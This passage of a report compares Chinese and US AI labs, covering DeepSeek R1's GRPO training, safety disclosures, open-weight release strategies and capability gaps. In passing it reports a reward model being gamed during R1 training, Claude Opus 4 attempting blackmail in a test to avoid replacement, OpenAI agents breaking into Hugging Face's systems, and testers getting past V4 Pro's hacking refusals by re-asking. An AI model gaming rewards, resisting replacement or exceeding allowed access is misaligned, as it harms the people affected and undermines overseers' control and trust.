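The broader rule didn't last long, so it probably kept out few papers, if any. The Chinese response may have had more effect, because young researchers had less to gain from a NeurIPS paper if CAST would ignore it. The December programme should give some idea of how many stayed away.

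### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on arXiv in January 2025, when it released the model. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement.

DeepSeek wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason without first studying worked solutions written by people. It started from V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it questions with answers that a program could check. For maths problems, the program gave 1 point if the model's final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily check whether they were right.

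The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.

#### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn these scores into changes to the model's weights. It compares the model's answers with each other:

1. The model answers the same question several times. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question, but four are enough for an example.
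2. The program scores each answer. Suppose the first and last are right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. The training software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

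As a formula, the advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

In the example, the mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. GRPO therefore works only on questions that the model gets right some of the time, which makes a set of questions that are hard enough but not too hard valuable.

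Two safeguards stop the model from changing too abruptly. For each answer, the software tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within the limits in brackets. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, ε was 10, so making a good answer more than 11 times as likely in one round brought no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, controls how heavily the formula penalizes that movement. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

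The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another model to predict how well an answer will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and the prediction is difficult because a long chain of reasoning may reverse direction halfway through. GRPO replaces this model's prediction with the group's mean.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it uses less computing power. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly matched it once the researchers tuned PPO.

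#### From R1-Zero to R1

The first result was a model called R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, though, and mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek fixed this in four more stages. The table shows the model's scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model follows open-ended instructions.

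| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Training on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% | 87.6% |

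The readable examples made the model easier to use but worse at maths, and the later stages recovered the loss. In the last stage, a second model scored how helpful the answers were. As training went on, R1 could learn to raise these scores without improving. In one experiment, the scores rose while the model got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used the scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

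### What peer review added

DeepSeek is one of the few AI companies that have let outside scientists examine a major model for a journal. In response to the reviewers, it described the model in less human terms and explained more about its training data and safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called the paper "a very welcome precedent".

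The changes in wording were limited. The *Nature* paper still describes an "aha moment" in which the model stops and reconsiders its work. But in the supplement, DeepSeek warns that R1 thinks aloud in the first person mostly because of choices by its engineers, who wanted it to sound natural, and admits that this could lead users to trust it too much.

#### Cost

The January 2025 version gave no training cost. The supplement puts it at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero accounts for $202,000, later training R1 for $82,000, and preparing examples for $10,000.

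The $294,000 covers only the step from V3-Base to R1. DeepSeek's earlier report on V3 put that model's final training run at about $5.6 million, at the same rental rate. The R1 figure also leaves out salaries and DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model with other chips. It shows that a lab that already has a strong base model can add reasoning cheaply, but a newcomer couldn't build R1 for that price.

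#### Data

V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It has 37 billion active parameters, so by the usual estimate its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The company says it didn't add any such text on purpose, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

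For reinforcement learning, the supplement lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 on coding, 22,000 on science, 15,000 on logic and 66,000 general ones. DeepSeek also searched its training data for copies of test questions and removed about six million texts in maths alone. It concedes that the search would miss reworded questions, so R1's scores on older tests may be too high.

#### Safety

The most useful safety result compares R1 with and without the filter DeepSeek uses in its own service. The filter checks conversations for risky keywords and sends any that match to V3 to determine whether to withdraw the answer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 gave a safe response 89.3% of the time with the filter and 35.0% without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3% and GPT-4o 72.7%, both with whatever filters their developers used.

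DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. The filter made less difference to the average across six tests, which was 95.0% with it and 85.9% without it. Still, people who download R1 don't get the filter. DeepSeek recommends that they build one, and the supplement includes the instructions DeepSeek gives to V3.

All these tests measure whether R1 refuses or avoids harmful content. DeepSeek's own test set has 28 categories, including gambling, cults, privacy and marriage ethics. The safety report doesn't measure how much R1 could help a skilled attacker, although the main paper warns that better reasoning could make the model's dangerous instructions easier to carry out. The main paper also says that further training could remove the model's safeguards.

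*Nature* put the peer-reviewed research on its cover, and a researcher in AI governance responded with a critical review in another journal. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, the researcher asks what standards should apply when companies start publishing large models as scientific achievements.

### What outsiders can repeat

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code to run them and a sample of the data. This lets other researchers check R1's test scores. They can also write their own version of GRPO from the published formulas and try it on another model. The release doesn't include everything they would need to repeat DeepSeek's own training run.

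| Item | What DeepSeek discloses about R1 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full layout and size | Very little |
| Base model's data | Amount, languages and general type | Which web pages and books |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | Number, subjects and a sample | The full set |
| Training method | Formulas, settings and stages | The training code |
| Compute and cost | Chips, hours and assumed rent for the R1 stages | Trial runs and salaries |
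| Failed attempts | Two methods, with reasons | Scores for those methods |
| Safety tests | Scores with and without the filter | How much help the model could give an attacker |

Even some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total. DeepSeek says this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a full set of about 208,000 questions. The supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, or 146,000 with the general ones included. There may be a simple explanation, such as a different set for R1-Zero, but someone trying to repeat the run would have to guess. Hugging Face started a public project, Open R1, to rebuild the missing parts.

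DeepSeek's experiments also suggest that the method depends on the model it starts from. Its first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no real improvement on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised in maths. The resulting model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. So size may not be the only factor, and a team that tried GRPO on an unsuitable small model could easily conclude that the paper was wrong.

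The failed attempts may be the most valuable part of the paper for a competitor. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning as well as the final answer, but the steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the system that scored them. It also tried the kind of search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but the search got stuck because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. Knowing this could save a rival months of computing time, though DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove that the ideas can't work.

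The same list is useful for judging newer releases. Park's description of Qwen4-Max, for example, covers the parameter counts, three changes to the design and 16 test results. These details help a rival copy the architecture, but not work out what the training cost or which experiments Alibaba abandoned.

### How methods pass between rivals

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a method from DeepSeek, one of the company's main competitors. According to ITHome, the model combines two kinds of attention layer, the part of a network that relates each piece of text to what came before. One is Moonshot's own KDA, which keeps a running summary of the text. The other is DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025 with an experimental version of V3.

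DSA first uses a small, low-compute component to estimate which earlier tokens are relevant, then compares the next token only with those. If it keeps 2,000 out of a million, the comparison takes about one five-hundredth of the work. The total saving is smaller because the component still has to process every earlier token. Qwen4-Max divides the work between its layers in a similar way.

DeepSeek had about a year to use DSA before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis's index. The two models differ in many other ways, so DSA can't explain the whole difference in scores, but Moonshot did get a useful method without having to invent it.

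Sharing a method can also benefit the lab that published it. ITHome reports that Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker, had K3.1 Pro running on its chips within two days of the model's release, partly by connecting DSA to its existing software for sparse attention. When several labs use the same method, chipmakers have a stronger reason to make it run well, which also helps DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek has borrowed a good deal itself. GRPO is a simplified form of PPO, which OpenAI researchers developed. DeepSeek used vLLM, a free program developed outside the company, to generate R1's practice answers during training.

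DeepSeek also used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models for its distillation experiments, which show how much a rival can gain from a strong model's answers. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another with reinforcement learning alone, the main method behind R1's reasoning. The first copy scored 72.6% on AIME and the second scored 47.0%.

### What the topics suggest about priorities

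Much of what Chinese labs publish is about getting more out of limited computing power. Mixture of experts, GRPO and sparse attention all reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model. The labs also often publish on long texts and agents, which matter to business customers. These topics could suggest that the labs care more about cheap, practical products than about reaching AGI first.

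The shortage of advanced chips makes that conclusion unreliable. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese and US research topics before and after the US restricted chip exports in October 2022. After the restrictions, Chinese research focused relatively more on compressing models, running and fine-tuning them efficiently, and using them on small devices. A lab that can't buy enough chips has to study efficiency, whether it wants to sell a cheap chatbot or build AGI first.

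Jin and colleagues call this pattern "consistent with" a response to the controls and don't claim to have proved the cause. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after they began, which gave labs everywhere a new reason to make large models cheaper to run.

Efficiency also helps a lab in a race, because halving the compute needed for a training step lets it train for twice as many steps on the same chips. Some of the popular topics are popular outside China too. Praas and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the largest and fastest-growing area at NeurIPS as a whole, so a Chinese paper on reinforcement learning may only show that its authors follow the field.

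Papers also show only the research a company was willing to publish. Still, the R1 paper is fairly direct about DeepSeek's ambitions. It predicts that models trained this way are "poised to surpass human capabilities" on tasks where a program can check the answers. The supplement reports the $294,000 training cost and adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

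## How does this compare with US developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and reveal little about how they trained them. But they usually publish much more than Chinese labs about the harm their models could do. These patterns have exceptions in both countries. The US chipmaker Nvidia releases its language models with much of their training data, while China's ByteDance keeps most of its best models closed.

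The table compares three leading labs from each country as of November 2026 and lists some exceptions.

| Item | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest model | Withheld | Released, except for a Moonshot version with more hacking skill | Nvidia releases its own; Alibaba and ByteDance withhold theirs |
| Weights of smaller models | OpenAI and Google release some, Anthropic none | Mostly released | |
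| Licence | Apache 2.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss | MIT for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5; revenue thresholds for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Meta has a revenue threshold like Moonshot's |
| Size and architecture | Withheld for flagships | Published | Alibaba described Qwen4-Max but withheld its weights |
| Training method | Outline | Often detailed, but without the full code | Nvidia publishes much of its code |
| Training data | General description at most | General description at most | Nvidia publishes much of its data |
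| Safety tests | Long reports that cover dangerous abilities | Shorter tests, mostly of refusals; Moonshot adds a hacking score | xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025 before publishing its safety tests |

### What US labs release

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it, and the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8. Google similarly sells access to its Gemini models and releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Anthropic has released no weights for any Claude model.

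Meta has changed course more than once. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that required companies with more than 700 million users to seek separate terms. The licence also barred people from using Llama to train other models, according to The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023). Many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. But in April 2026, Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

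Meta then returned to open weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. On 15 October it released an open version of Muse Spark, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta plans to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

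Muse Spark Open's licence sets the same revenue threshold for hosting as Kimi K3's. A company whose group earned more than $20 million in the past 12 months must sign an agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

Meta's policy is now closer to Alibaba's than to Anthropic's. Both withhold their newest flagship models, release smaller or older ones, and put conditions on large companies that want to host the bigger of these.

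Nvidia is more open than any of the Chinese labs in the table. It publishes weights, training recipes and much of the training data for its Nemotron models, so they come closer to meeting the Open Source Initiative's standard than R1 or Kimi K3 do. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models. PYMNTS points out that a bank can keep its customers' audio in-house with one recent release, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which transcribes recorded calls on a single chip.

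Chinese companies have also moved both toward and away from openness. The search company Baidu followed a closed strategy before it began openly releasing some of its flagship models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Alibaba has gone back and forth, as described earlier.

### What labs publish about safety

US labs usually release a major model with a "system card", a report on tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and on the safeguards the lab added. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is more than 100 pages long. It covers whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and describes a fictional scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

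Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. "High" requires the safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

OpenAI adapted this approach for gpt-oss. It trained a copy of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the High threshold.

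US labs have also begun to publish reports on serious incidents. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

The Chinese labs' reports are generally shorter and concentrate on whether the model refuses harmful requests or gives acceptable answers:

- DeepSeek's supplement to the *Nature* paper on R1, discussed in the previous section, is unusually detailed but doesn't measure how much help the model could give a skilled attacker.
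- Z.ai's technical report on GLM-4.5 gives the model's scores on multiple-choice questions about topics such as ethics, privacy and mental health.
- Alibaba earned no points for Qwen3's risks in the transparency index. It has released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that flag harmful requests and answers, which users can run alongside another model.
- Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 compares its responses to automatically generated harmful requests with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

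Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%.

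DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on what appears to be the same test, according to a table published by ITHome. If these figures are right, the unrestricted model would have been better at hacking than a rival that people could already download, and the released model is slightly worse than that rival. Moonshot ran the tests itself, and nobody had independently verified the results at launch.

Removing the material from the training data probably also suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse. People can often undo refusal training, but they would have to teach the model anything it never learned.

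Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had much weaker protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). In a separate AISI study, DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

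Public weights make it easier for outsiders to run their own safety tests. AISI, for example, uses weights for research that an API wouldn't allow. But by the time outsiders can test a newly released model this way, other people may already have copies.

Long safety reports don't prove that a lab is safe, and US labs differ a good deal. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gives failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the US and Mistral in France in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models in general rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

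### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, scored 13 of them, and let companies clarify the information about their practices.

The website Aigazine lists most of the total scores, and its figures for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta average 30, as reported earlier. The table, which leaves out some smaller developers, combines these scores with details of who compiled each company's information, taken from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

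| Company | Model | Weights released? | Who compiled the information | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Google | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Meta | 31 |
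| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Yes | Index team | 26 |

Anthropic is the best comparison for the Chinese companies because it didn't submit a report either. It still scored 14 points more than DeepSeek and 20 more than Alibaba, so cooperation with the researchers can't explain those differences.

The other differences between the countries are small. OpenAI and Meta each wrote their own reports, and OpenAI finished three points ahead of DeepSeek and Meta one point behind it. IBM's score shows that a company can release weights and also disclose nearly everything else on the list. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

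The index covers neither Moonshot nor Z.ai. Its 2025 scores are also hard to compare with those from earlier editions. The average fell, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had made several indicators harder to satisfy.

### How far behind are open models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries' labs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It calculated this in three steps:

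1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the open-weight model with the highest index score.
2. It looked for the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days between the two dates and averaged the results.

To test for a significant difference, Epoch recalculated the index many times with random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these calculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher central score, the gap grew to six months.

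For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a few days later, scored 153.5. K2.6 hadn't caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on the stricter test, but it may have on the looser one, because the scores are uncertain by several points.

Epoch also measured the gap in index points and got an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, was about as far behind the company's flagship, GPT-5, as the best open models were behind the frontier in early 2026.

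Closed Chinese models aren't necessarily ahead of open ones. Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, without releasing its weights, on the same day that Kimi K2.6 came out. The preview scored 150.2, slightly lower than K2.6.

#### The British estimate

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

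In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test used simulated company networks. In the main one, the model had to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test. The networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

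The open models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models appear to have moved closer to closed ones in hacking. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months on a separate hacking index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

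#### What could distort these estimates

Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks and do worse on private ones. Closed labs also sometimes don't release their most capable models, and the index leaves out models without enough public results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

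Other problems could make open models look worse than they are. People who test Chinese models on private questions often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these hosts may run the models poorly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, also criticises Epoch and CAISI for testing models with only simple software. Developers train their models to use more elaborate coding tools, so a simple set-up may not show what the models can do for a paying user.

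The type of task can matter more than any of this. Kimi K3 came first among all models on a test in which people compare website designs, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths questions. Some US models scored close to 90%.

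### Does Kimi K3.1 Pro close the gap?

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If the gap with US developers is four months, K3.1 Pro should lose to these models on most tests. ITHome's table, which appears to come from Moonshot, allows a rough check. The counts below exclude tests marked as internal.

| Type of test | Number of tests | K3.1 Pro beats every US model listed |
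|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 2 |
| Using tools and completing tasks | 21 | 10 |
| Reasoning, knowledge and images | 8 | 1 |
| Hacking | 2 | 0 |

Some tests list only one or two US scores, so the counts make K3.1 Pro look slightly stronger than it is. Still, by Moonshot's figures, the gap has almost disappeared on many tasks where a model can search the web or run programs. It remains large when the model has to rely more on its own knowledge and reasoning.

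On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 70.0% with tools, and the best US model scored 67.7%. Without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 51.1%, compared with 59.8% for the best US model. On a subset called HLE-Diamond, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% and the best US model scored 65.8%.

Individual results can be misleading. PYMNTS reported that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test. Moonshot's table shows a similar result on a test called Frontier Finance, where K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 45.0, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8.

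Some outside evidence supports Moonshot's numbers. Alibaba, a competitor with no reason to inflate the result, tested K3.1 Pro on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got a slightly higher score than Moonshot did.

The independent Agent Arena ranking is less favourable, placing K3.1 Pro 13th overall. Its position is based on signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 real sessions. K3.1 Pro improved results by an estimated 5.1% compared with the average model, up from 0.9% for K3.

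The hacking scores are a poor measure of the general gap between Chinese and US models because Moonshot deliberately lowered its own model's scores. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 20.7 on ExploitGym, a hacking test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what an unrestricted K3.1 Pro would have scored.

The four-month estimate therefore seems too high for some office and research tasks and too low for the hardest academic questions. Epoch and AISI both made their estimates before K3.1 Pro came out, so neither estimate contradicts this.

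### Why do US labs keep their weights closed?

The usual safety argument for keeping models closed is that a lab can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. According to AISI, the gap between closed and open models therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare before attackers may be able to download a model with similar skills.

Some recent evidence suggests that this danger is real. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

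Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't.

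US labs have also been fairly open about their commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's research group, told The Verge that year that the company had to balance the benefits of sharing against the possible harm to its business. In 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the most advanced models closed. Mark Zuckerberg has meanwhile suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

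Critics reply that the safety argument also protects the labs' market position. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open partly supports them. Its revenue threshold stops large cloud companies from undercutting Meta, but doesn't prevent a criminal from downloading and misusing the model.

The risk of misuse explains why a lab would withhold its newest model better than why it would withhold an old one. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's hacking tests, so hackers can already download a model of about that ability. Releasing Opus 4.5 for download would probably add little to the danger from hacking, though it might add to dangers AISI didn't test, such as help with biological weapons. It would also show competitors how Anthropic designs its models and let other companies sell access to Opus 4.5.

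## Why do Chinese companies give models away, and why do some stop?

If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, it would give away the product it sells. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights takes the same risk, so it must either expect something in return or have little to lose. Company founders and analysts have given at least six reasons for publishing weights, and how well each reason fits a company depends largely on how that company makes money.

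### Recruiting and reputation

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained his reasons for giving models away in an interview with a Chinese business publication in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect its inventions if it published them. Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, and that even OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its staff, who build up know-how by doing the research.

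Liang thinks openness helps to attract and keep such people because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian research group Takshashila, quotes him as calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

Liang also said that publishing cost DeepSeek nothing. This was close to the truth in 2024, when the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the research and DeepSeek had no consumer app. DeepSeek priced its API only slightly above cost, so it had little profit to lose to other companies that hosted its models. The claim is harder to apply to a lab that depends on API revenue, and perhaps to DeepSeek itself now that it has outside investors.

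Nobody seems to have measured how much openness helps labs hire. Publishing papers without the weights would still earn engineers some of the same credit, but public weights let outsiders check the papers' claims.

A good release can also impress investors. *免费的代价*, an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, describes how Z.ai has twice launched a model anonymously. In August 2026, it offered a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and more than 500,000 people tried it. Six days later, Z.ai revealed that the model was its own and released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. When it did the same with GLM-5 in February, its share price rose by more than 38% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to the model's quality rather than the release of its weights.

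### Customers who won't send data to China

TMTPost adds that anonymity kept testers from marking Z.ai's model down for being Chinese. Distrust of Chinese AI also gives labs a reason to release weights. A foreign bank that would not send customer records to a server in Beijing can run a downloaded model itself or pay a host in its own country. TMTPost counts more than ten outside companies that offer Kimi K3, including the US hosts Together AI and Fireworks, and many of them bought their own chips to run it.

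It is hard to tell how many customers choose these models for this reason. The chief executive of Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, says the company halved its AI spending by switching to Kimi and GLM, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. The delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks. Price clearly matters to Coinbase, but it might not have switched if the models had been available only through servers in China.

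Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove every political risk. Inc. Russia reports that the US Congress is looking into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb and the coding start-up Cursor.

An open model can also advertise a lab's paid work. MiniMax released the weights of its M3 model in June 2026. In September, the Saudi state-backed company Humain launched an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax. According to TMTPost, MiniMax built the model by training M3 on more than a trillion further tokens of Arabic text.

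### Borrowing other companies' chips

A lab needs a fixed number of chips for some weeks or months to train a model, but it needs more chips for every new user it serves. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a mass-market AI service uses ten to a hundred times as many chips as training. A lab that can't buy enough advanced chips because of US export controls might therefore be able to train a strong model but not serve everyone who wants it.

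In July 2026, Moonshot ran out of computing power and stopped accepting new users two days after launching Kimi K3, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Once the weights were public, outside hosts could serve the people Moonshot had turned away. Moonshot had promised the weights at launch, as the blog Interconnected notes, so the shortage didn't prompt the release. But the company may well have seen the shortage coming.

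Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that Chinese labs release weights mainly because they lack chips. They point out that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity and that older chips can run models well enough. Alibaba, which has the country's largest cloud business, has released more models than anyone, while smaller labs with less computing power often kept theirs closed at first. Meta released Llama even though export controls didn't affect it.

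These examples show that a lab without a chip shortage can have good reasons to release weights, but a shortage may still matter to a lab that has one. Spare chips in someone else's data centre help Moonshot only if it can afford to rent them. Alibaba is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because it has usually withheld its largest models, which are the hardest to serve. A company with plenty of its own chips also has the least need for other companies to host its models.

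### Selling cloud services around a free model

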